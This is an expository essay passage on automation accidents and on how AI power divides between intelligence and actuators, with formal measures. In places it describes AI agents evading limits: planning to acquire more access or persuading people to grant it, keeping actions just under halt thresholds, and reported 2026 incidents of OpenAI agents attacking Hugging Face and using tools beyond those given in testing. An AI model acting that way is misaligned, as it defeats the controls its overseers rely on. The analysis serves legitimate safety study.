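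The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that simple parts had produced a complicated result, and that a program will keep following a normally sound instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. But he also noted that automation helped to end the crash. The exchange had installed its automatic halt because it expected events too fast for people to handle, and Bostrom thought that safety measures for advanced AI would also have to work without relying on someone to watch and step in.

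### Thousands of smaller crashes

The E-mini's last drop took half a second. In a 2013 paper, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched price records from January 2006 to February 2011 for similar events in individual US shares. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day.

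For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that he is in trouble. They then looked at whether very short events differed from longer ones in more than duration. The sizes of the longer events roughly followed a power law, in which the probability of an event larger than x is proportional to

x^(−α)

for some constant α. This pattern broke down for crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. Johnson and colleagues concluded that at these speeds people drop out and the market consists only of programs reacting to one another, often with similar strategies.

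Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012) examined the four most volatile months of roughly the same period and attributed such events mainly to a type of order that US rules allow. Normally an exchange must check whether another one offers a better price. A trader who uses this type of order takes over that duty, and can then buy or sell through many price levels on a single exchange immediately. One large order, even one that a person decided to send, can therefore move a price ten steps in a few milliseconds, so a very fast crash is not in itself evidence that programs were reacting to one another.

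Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied extreme price movements over ten-second intervals and found that high-speed traders usually traded against the movement, which would dampen it. But they traded with the movement when several shares moved sharply at the same time.

Most of Johnson's events probably did little harm, because a fall of 0.8 per cent takes 40 cents off a $50 share and prices often recovered almost at once. The number of events is good evidence that prices regularly move too fast for people to intervene, though it does little to show that intervention was needed.

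### Knight Capital

Two years after the Flash Crash, a software fault nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that counted how many shares the router had already bought or sold, and it never tested whether the old function still worked afterward. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. A technician forgot to install the new code on one server, and nobody checked the work.

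On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the stock market opened at 9:30, the new code worked on seven servers, but the signal switched on the old function on the eighth. That server kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to the router.

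In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. A group of investors rescued it, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco.

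Each trade happened too fast for a person to stop, but 45 minutes was long enough to disconnect a computer. Senior staff saw a huge position building up as soon as the market opened, but they did not know where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. Knight also had no procedure for shutting the router down. Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those too. This was Wiener's ataxia, because Knight's staff could act but lacked the information to act well.

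An automatic limit would have helped more than faster staff. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. One of Knight's trading groups already used strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

### The Slammer worm

Knight's router ran on a handful of computers that one company owned. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so switching off a single machine doesn't stop it. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked computers through a flaw in certain Microsoft database software. Microsoft had offered a fix for the flaw six months earlier.

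The worm was only 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four sentences. Once on a computer, it sent copies of itself to random Internet addresses as fast as the connection allowed. It didn't check whether an address belonged to a vulnerable computer, or even to any computer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) calculated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the number would grow about 130-fold while an operator took one minute to react.

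A worm of this kind slows down as it runs out of targets. If p is the share of vulnerable computers it has infected, then in a simple model

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)

where k is the initial growth rate, which is ln 2/8.5 per second for Slammer. With 75,000 vulnerable computers and a single infected one at the start, the model predicts that the worm would infect 90 per cent in under three minutes. The real worm took up to ten, because its own copies clogged the networks that carried them. ScienceBlog reports that the researchers observed more than 75,000 infected machines within that time.

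*Inside the Slammer Worm*, a later article by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, concluded that the worm had spread too fast for any human response to be effective. Network operators blocked its traffic over the next few hours, and restarting a computer removed it. By then, the researchers wrote in a passage quoted by IT World Canada, it had caused network outages, cancelled flights, interference with elections and cash machine failures. It also reached the computers of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor had been shut down for repairs since the year before.

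Slammer did all this even though it wasn't designed to damage the computers it infected. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the computers' hard drives. The harm was limited partly by luck. To wipe 75,000 databases, the worm would have needed a few more lines of code from its author but no more intelligence.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

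Two months later, during the invasion of Iraq, automated Patriot air defences killed three allied airmen. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers. The computer tracks objects in the air, classifies them and recommends which to shoot at. In automatic mode it also fires unless the crew stops it. The designers included this mode because a ballistic missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond.

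In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the UK Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, the descending aircraft's path fitted the computer's very broad description of a missile that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification request, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed.

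The crew had about a minute to decide. They could check the aircraft's path and the missing reply, and both seemed to confirm an attack. They could not easily compare this with what other units saw because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry found that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had not covered how to recognise a false alarm. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it turned.

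On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005, a panel of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions and Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,500 friendly flights to each missile. Many batteries might track the same flight, so even a very small error rate could be expected to kill someone. The panel wanted crews to have more control and a better picture of the airspace. Having a person approve each launch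 was not enough when nearly all of that person's information came from the computer that might be wrong.

### A false alarm in 1983

The most dangerous error of this kind happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, though it caused no harm. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system wrongly reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more.

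The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the glow of rocket engines. But the system could only raise an alarm. Petrov had to report his judgement to his superiors, and only people above him could decide to retaliate. A missile from the United States would take nearly half an hour to arrive, so he had several minutes to consider whether the warning made sense.

Petrov later explained why he reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he did not trust the new system, which he knew well as an engineer. Independent ground radars showed nothing. He also said he had not been sure. The Patriot crew had less time and fewer independent sources than Petrov did, and their training discouraged doubt.

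Much of this story rests on Petrov's own account, and some specialists doubt that Soviet leaders would have launched missiles on a satellite warning alone. If they are right, newspapers have exaggerated his importance, and the separation of warning from firing mattered more, because other people could still have questioned the alarm if he had believed it.

### Harm and power

None of these systems could reason, plan or solve a new problem. Patriot's computer could predict where an object was going, but it could not infer that an aircraft near an allied base was probably an ally. A system without intelligence can therefore do great harm if it is fast and has direct access to something important. Slammer did so without even belonging to an organisation that people trusted.

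These cases refute the view that AI will become dangerous only when it becomes very intelligent. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view that intelligence is the main source of power, because hardly anyone in them got an outcome they had chosen, and causing harm is not the same as having power. Knight lost $460 million, and the crew in Kuwait killed two allies. Knight's router had an enormous effect on the market for 45 minutes, but it wasn't powerful in this sense, because nobody was controlling that effect. Stuxnet did achieve what its makers wanted, but it was carrying out a plan they had given it.

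More intelligence would probably have prevented several of the accidents. A router that understood its task would have noticed that 212 small orders do not require 4 million trades, and the fund's program could have slowed down when the price collapsed. Intelligence can therefore make a fast system with wide access safer if its aims match those of its operators, but it makes the system harder to stop if they differ. The harm ended when it did in large part because Knight's router did not look for another way to trade when staff finally cut it off, and Slammer did not change its method when operators blocked it.

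Speed is arguably a form of intelligence. Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Such a system would have an advantage in planning because it could do more reasoning each minute. Slammer did no reasoning and just repeated one action thousands of times a second. An AI agent could both reason and act quickly, while its operators might respond no faster than Knight's did. In July 2026, OpenAI found out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

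### What circuit breakers can and can't stop

Shortly after the Flash Crash, *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for "deep breath mechanisms", meaning brief, standardised halts when prices swing too far. From June 2010, US exchanges paused trading for five minutes in any of the 500 largest companies whose share price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. They later extended and refined the rule.

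A circuit breaker addresses Wiener's problem by cutting the time needed to notice, decide and act to almost nothing. It works only if computers can measure a quantity that reaches a set limit before the serious harm is done. Prices and trading positions suit this well. Slammer would have been harder to stop this way, because the networks it crossed had thousands of owners and no common switch.

A halt must also leave things in a safe state. An exchange can stop for five seconds with little harm, but a Patriot battery that pauses during a real attack may let a missile through. Even in markets, halts can interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, the new rules produced nearly 1,300 halts. Many were in funds that hold a collection of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund while some of its shares were not trading.

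People can also change their behaviour because they know the limit. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent. As prices approached the first limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which pushed prices towards the limit faster. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it had opened, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. The E-mini's breaker had stopped programs that took no account of it. An AI agent that can plan would be more like the investors in China, who anticipated the halt, than like the fund's selling program. It might keep each of its trades small enough never to trigger a halt.

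## Can the contributions of intelligence and actuators be separated?

The fund's selling program and the Slammer worm had enormous effects with hardly any intelligence, whereas a capable AI model in storage has no effect. Most AI systems fall between these extremes, and when one achieves something, people disagree about how much was due to its intelligence and how much to the things it could act on. Researchers in control theory, information theory and AI have developed measures that help with this question, although most of them were studying other problems.

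### Ashby's law

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, which applies to anything that tries to keep a result steady while outside events disturb it. Suppose a hospital has to treat eight poisons, each of which needs a different antidote. If it stocks only four antidotes, it can't cure every patient, however good its doctors are. In general, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to cancel. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the reason, which is that a controller that responds in the same way to two different disturbances will get two different results. In symbols,

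V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcome. K is the variety that passive buffering removes, as a thick wall does when it evens out the temperature of a room. If we measure variety in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2 of the number of possibilities, eight poisons have 3 bits and four antidotes have 2. Without buffering, at least 1 bit remains, which means at least two different outcomes. Some patients recover and others don't.

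Ashby's summary, which the Cybernetics Society reproduces, was that "only variety can destroy variety". Intelligence still matters under this law, although the law seems to favour the view that actuators matter most, since responses are things a controller can do. The law states only the minimum variety of responses needed, so a hospital with all eight antidotes will still lose patients if nobody can tell the poisons apart. The law also assumes that no single response works for two disturbances. If a doctor discovered that one antidote treats two of the poisons, the hospital would need only seven.

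### What a controller knows and what it can change

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, added the controller's knowledge to the calculation. They proved that the uncertainty a controller can remove from a system is at most what it could remove blind, plus the information it has about the system's state. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

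where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. A switch that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and a switch that is certainly off has none. The limit is

ΔH(with sensor) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C)

where ΔH is the reduction in entropy and I(X; C) is the information that the controller's state C carries about the system's state X.

Their simplest example is a single switch, set at random to on or off, that the controller can flip or leave alone. If the controller can't see the switch, neither choice reduces the uncertainty about its position, because a random switch is still random after a flip. A controller that can see the switch flips it only when it is on, so the switch always ends up off, and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty.

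The answer changes with a different actuator. A reset button that turns the switch off from either position would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without any information, so a sensor would add nothing. Touchette and Lloyd point out that their controller needs information only because flipping does not merge the two states into one. Some actuators are therefore very useful even to a system that knows nothing about its surroundings, as Slammer's random copying showed.

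In a later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd specify that the blind term is the largest reduction in uncertainty possible from any starting distribution, because an observation changes the range of states the controller has to handle. If the sensor is wrong 11 per cent of the time and the switch starts at random, the controller can remove only about half a bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is always wrong, the controller always leaves the switch on, so no uncertainty remains, but the outcome is the opposite of the intended one. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that removing uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient.

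### Eight switches

Suppose there are eight switches, each equally likely to be on or off. An agent wants all eight off, and it can see the first m and flip the first k. It can guarantee that a switch ends up off only if it can both see and flip it, so the number it can guarantee is the smaller of m and k. Each of the other switches has an even chance of ending up off.

| Switches it sees | Switches it can flip | Sure to fix | Chance that all eight end up off |
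|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 64 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 64 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | certain |

An agent that sees eight switches and can flip two can remove exactly as much uncertainty as one that sees two and can flip eight. Touchette and Lloyd's limit explains why. Flipping switches without seeing them removes no uncertainty, so the agent has to rely on information. An agent that can flip only two switches has four possible actions, so at most 2 bits of what it sees can affect what it does. An agent that sees only two switches has just 2 bits of information to use.

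The example also shows why it is hard to divide the credit. If the agent that sees and flips five switches loses either its sight or its ability to flip them, it can't be sure of fixing any. By this test, sight and flips each deserve all the credit, which adds up to 200 per cent. We can still say what a small change would add. An agent that sees eight switches and can flip two would gain nothing from better eyesight, but one more flip would double its chance of success.

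### Reasoning and planning

These calculations measure information, which is different from intelligence. The number m describes the agent's sensors. Once the agent sees a switch, it needs only the rule "if it is on, flip it", so a one-line program would do as well as a superintelligence.

Reasoning would matter if the switches were related. Suppose that switches 5 to 8 always match switches 1 to 4, and that the agent can see only the first four but can flip all eight. If it works out the pattern, it can turn all eight off; otherwise it can be sure of only four. But I(X; C) depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't measure how hard an inference is. For example, the product of two large primes contains complete information about both, yet no one can recover them in a reasonable time if they are large enough. Information of this kind limits what a perfect reasoner could do, and actual agents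 may fall far below that limit, by an amount that depends partly on their intelligence.

Planning has a larger effect, because an agent may be able to plan its way to more switches. Suppose an agent sees all eight switches but can reach only the first two, because locked covers protect the rest. Turning off the reachable switches in a particular order releases the cover over the next two. An agent that works this out will control four switches after one round, six after two and all eight after three, while one that doesn't will still control two. Both agents started with identical actuators. An observer who arrived at the end might attribute the first agent's success to its actuators, although it acquired most of them through planning.

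In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, both agents have the same contextual capabilities but very different reachable ones. An agent can also use its actuators to gain information. One that can flip all eight switches but sees only two might flip a hidden one and notice that the room gets darker. The contributions of intelligence and actuators are therefore easier to separate at one moment than over a longer period, when each can increase the other. How much they can increase also depends on the panel. If someone has welded the covers shut, the better planner, like the other, can still flip only two switches.

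### Power as a range of options

Ashby's law and Touchette and Lloyd's limit concern a single aim, such as a steady result. But power usually means being able to do many things, including some that a person doesn't currently need. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of such options in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actuators to its own future sensors. In symbols,

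E = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors receive later, and the maximum runs over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If its actions make no difference, empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about any one of N results that it can tell apart, empowerment is log₂ N bits. According to Salge and colleagues, the formula applies equally to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

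On the panel, an agent that already knows the state of the switches it sees has an empowerment equal to the smaller of m and k, because only effects that it can later perceive count. The formula has no term for intelligence, so a brilliant program and a dull one with the same sensors and actuators have the same empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) interprets empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, and notes that a particular controller may achieve less than this capacity. Empowerment therefore comes close to measuring the contribution of access alone.

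Being able to cause many effects is of little use if none of them is the one you want. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure of how likely a person would be to attain each of many goals if they pursued it. They prove a chain of inequalities,

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

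where G is the person's goal, ξ is the sequence of events that follows, and A is the person's actions. B is a quantity that grows with the person's ability to attain their goals. If a person reliably gets whatever they choose, an observer can tell from events what they chose. Events can't reveal more about the goal than the person's actions convey, and actions can't convey more than E, the empowerment. (In this version, E counts effects on the world instead of on the person's own sensors.)

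Someone who can attain many goals must therefore have considerable empowerment, but the reverse doesn't follow. Imagine a lift that is stuck between floors but has a panel that can set the lighting to any of a million colours. The passenger has about 20 bits of empowerment and can't get to any floor. Suppose instead that the lift works, but each button leads to the floor above the one on its label, and the top button leads to the ground floor. An observer who knew the wiring could tell from each journey where the passenger wanted to go, but a passenger who trusted the labels would never get there. A more intelligent passenger might notice the pattern, press the button below and arrive every time. The actuators would be the same, so the improvement would come entirely from intelligence.

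Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran simulations in random environments. Empowerment, goal attainment and how much events revealed about a goal were correlated, but these measures agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

### The value of a position to a perfect agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead of information. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is the average value that an optimal agent could obtain from a given position over many possible goals. They describe each goal by a function R that assigns a reward to every state of the world. The formula is

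POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where s is the agent's position and V*(s) is the total reward that a perfect agent would expect to collect from there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting position, because the agent did not choose it, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

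Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state averages 1/2. If it can also move to a second state and stay in the better one, it averages 2/3, and with n states in total it averages n/(n + 1). On the panel, an agent that can flip two switches has 4 arrangements to choose from, and one that can flip all eight has 256. For comparison, the table includes an agent that picks an arrangement at random and keeps it.

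| Average reward | 1 arrangement | 4 arrangements | 256 arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent that always picks the best | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.996 |

The increase from 0.5 to 0.8 requires both more options and better judgement, because more options don't help an agent that picks at random, and better judgement doesn't help if there is only one option. We therefore can't divide the increase into a part that comes from intelligence and a part that comes from actuators.

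POWER corresponds to the lower row. It fixes the position and assumes an optimal agent, whereas Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence fixes the agent and averages over environments. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends POWER to suboptimal agents. The difference between the two versions is how much an agent loses through its own mistakes. This is one way to separate the contributions of intelligence and actuators, but only for a given set of options.

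The result also depends heavily on which goals we average over, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. With random rewards, two flips seem almost as good as eight (0.8 versus 0.996), but if the only goal is to turn everything off, eight flips always succeed and two succeed one time in 64. Their proofs cover finite decision problems in which the agent knows its current state. The proofs also treat everyone else as part of the environment, although real power often depends on opponents who adapt.

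### Intelligence and actuators as inputs to production

Economists face a similar problem when they ask how much of a factory's output comes from its workers and how much from its machines. They often ask instead how easily one input can replace the other, which they measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If machines become 1 per cent more expensive relative to labour, a firm that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of labour to machines by σ per cent.

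We can apply this to an AI by treating intelligence, I, and actuators, A, as the two inputs. A standard formula with equal weights is

Y = (½ I^ρ + ½ A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and Y is the output. Imagine a laboratory with one robot, so that A is 1, and suppose its owner replaces one planner with a hundred copies, so that I rises from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1 in every case, but its final level depends enormously on σ.

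| Elasticity of substitution | Output when I = 100 | Output when I = 10,000 | Limit as I keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the smaller input decides) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30.25 | 2,550 | none |

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2/(1/I + 1/A). With A fixed at 1, 1/A stays at 1, so output can't exceed 2 even with infinite intelligence. For the owner with a hundred planners, a hundred more would raise output by only 0.5 per cent, but a second robot would nearly double it. When σ is 2, a hundred more planners would raise output by 89 per cent and a second robot by about 8 per cent. The eight switches have an elasticity of zero, since the smaller of m and k determines the result.

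Much of the dispute about AI is over the value of σ. People who think an AI would be helpless without robots and factories are in effect claiming that σ is well below 1. Amodei's limiting factors, such as the time cells take to grow, are reasons to expect a low σ in biology. Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence would need very few observations implies a high σ, because thinking would replace experiments. Even if the two sides agreed about how intelligent an AI will be and what it can act on, their forecasts could differ by a factor of 15, as 1.98 and 30.25 do.

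However, a value of σ below 1 does not show that an AI's power would remain small. With equal weights and A fixed at 1, the limit on output is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8 and 512 when σ is 0.9. The limit also depends on the weights. If σ is 0.5 but intelligence has a weight of 90 per cent, the limit rises from 2 to 10. Someone who argues that physical bottlenecks will keep an AI weak therefore needs to show that the bottlenecks are severe, not only that they exist.

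The number probably also differs between tasks and over time. It is likely high for writing software, where a better programmer can do far more with the same computer, and low for repairing a power line. It is usually higher in the long run, because people have time to find methods that use less of whatever is scarce.

No one has measured σ for an AI's power in general. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it for AI research, using about ten years of data on four leading AI companies, with computing power and researchers' thinking as the inputs. One version of their model implied that the two inputs were substitutes. Another, which accounted for experiments on the most advanced models needing more computing power as those models grow, implied that they were complements. The data were too limited to show which version was right.

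Intelligence also lacks a natural unit. A hundred copies of a planner do a hundred times as much planning, but it is unclear what it would mean for one planner to be a hundred times as intelligent. Measuring intelligence on a different scale could therefore change the estimate of σ even if the AI stayed the same.

The larger problem is that the calculation keeps A fixed, while Yudkowsky's main argument is that an intelligent agent would get more actuators. If σ is 0.5 and the hundred planners increase the number of robots from 1 to 10, output rises to about 18, far above the limit of 2, even though intelligence is no better at replacing robots than before. The elasticity describes what an AI can do with a given set of actuators, so forecasting its later power also requires estimating how quickly it could acquire more.

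### Power as a whole

Some writers describe an AI's power as a whole, without dividing it into contributions from intelligence and actuators. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) introduced the term "prepotent" for an AI system or technology that meets two conditions. First, its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should.

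Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might make an AI prepotent, each of which combines intelligence and actuators differently. An AI might outperform the world's best scientists and engineers together, which would take great intelligence and the means to build its designs. It might copy itself and consume resources too fast for people to intervene. They compare this to a virus that kills a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense, since the virus only has to get past the immune system. Or an AI might manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, in which case people would be its actuators. Because such different abilities could have the same result, they deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence.

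Prepotence depends on what humans can do, so an AI could become prepotent after deployment without the AI itself changing, for example if people lost the skills they needed to manage without it. A system would not be prepotent if people could stop it by acting together but failed to agree, however much damage it did. Because the definition refers to outcomes, developers can't tell from a model's test scores alone whether it applies. Critch and Krueger list failure to recognise prepotence before deployment as one way a catastrophe could begin.

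Sienicki and Sienicki name the ingredients instead of setting a threshold. They write an AI's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for its cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority that people have delegated to it, and k for coordination with other systems and people. The last symbol, η, covers the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. Intelligence is therefore one ingredient among several, and what an AI can act on depends on at least two others, resources and authority.

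Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify the form of the function F. They state that the expression isn't calibrated, that an AI can have power without every ingredient, and that increasing one ingredient does not necessarily increase the risk. This makes the expression useful as a checklist. For example, an evaluator who has tested a model's reasoning can use it to remember to ask who will approve the model's payments. But it can't settle the dispute, because it is compatible with any elasticity of substitution, so Yudkowsky and Lee could both accept it.

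To calibrate F, researchers would have to vary the ingredients separately. The smallest useful experiment would test two models, each with two sets of tools, to see whether the better tools helped the better model more. Anthropic ran part of such an experiment with its robot dog tests, in which it changed the model but kept the same robot. A full experiment, with five ingredients at three levels each, would require testing 243 combinations, and the results might hold only in the environment tested. Researchers would also have to make sure that each agent used only the tools it was given, which OpenAI failed to do when it tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

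## Is it safer to limit an AI's intelligence or what it can act on?

In November 2026, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the options under discussion were to keep future models inside the laboratories or to stop training more advanced ones. Keeping a model in the laboratory limits what it can act on, while stopping training limits how intelligent it becomes.

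People who think an AI's power comes mostly from its actuators would restrict what it is connected to, and would accept even a very capable system as long as its access stayed narrow. Others think power comes mostly from intelligence. They would limit capability itself, because they expect a sufficiently capable system to eventually get around such restrictions by finding more access or persuading people to grant it.

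Restrictions on access apply only to a particular deployment, so they no longer apply if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere, whereas a model that never learned to attack computers still can't do so after it is stolen. The risk of theft was part of the reason Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

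### Systems that only answer questions

In the early 2010s Karnofsky proposed tool AI as a way to get the benefits of great intelligence without giving it actuators. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes his comparison of an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows it to the user along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one, and has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another.

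Bostrom discussed a similar system, which he called an oracle, and noted that people can easily check some kinds of answer. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with help from a research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, said they had verified it. A proof that passes such a check is valid whatever the model was trying to do. But nobody can check an economic policy or a new drug this way, because people have to try it to learn whether it works.

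Answers also change the world when people act on them. Gwern points out that people ask for directions in order to follow them, so an app that controls no vehicles still changes the traffic. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 45 + 2,000/100 = 65 minutes.

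An app now shows drivers a side street that joins the two narrow roads and takes almost no time. Each driver can save time by using both narrow roads, so the app recommends this to all of them. Each trip then takes 4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes, and a driver who went back to a wide road would need 85. Each recommendation was correct for the driver who received it, but together they made every trip 15 minutes longer, an effect mathematicians call Braess's paradox.

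A more capable system might choose an answer for its effect on the reader. In the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a participant imagines a system that has to get rid of a patient's disease. It predicts how the patient would react to various reports and picks one that frightens the patient to death, which also ends the disease. The reply is that a tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it, so it would not search for wording with a particular effect. Today's chatbots don't fully meet this condition, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and wording affects those ratings.

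An AI's honest answer could also undermine a limit on what it can act on. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, considers an owner who asks an AI for the best plan to achieve some goal. The plan has to use the owner's resources as effectively as possible, and these include money, influence and the AI itself. The AI may be better at carrying out the plan than anyone else, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner can refuse, but only by choosing a plan that seems worse.

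### The cost of keeping a person in between

Gwern expects most owners to let their systems act, because a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. If that person accounts for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. The faster the model becomes, the more its owner gains by letting it act alone. Suppose a model takes 30 seconds per step and a person takes another 30 to approve it. Removing the person would double the speed. If a newer model needs only 3 seconds, removing the person would cut each step from 33 seconds to 3, making the process 11 times as fast.

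Keeping a person involved may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it learns when acting doesn't help.

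The economic argument has held up well. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and 16 days later the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that turned GPT-4 into an agent with access to the web. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* explains that laboratories make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Laboratories also use agentic systems in their own work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's staff can connect the models they use internally to the wider Internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, even after the incidents of July and September 2026.

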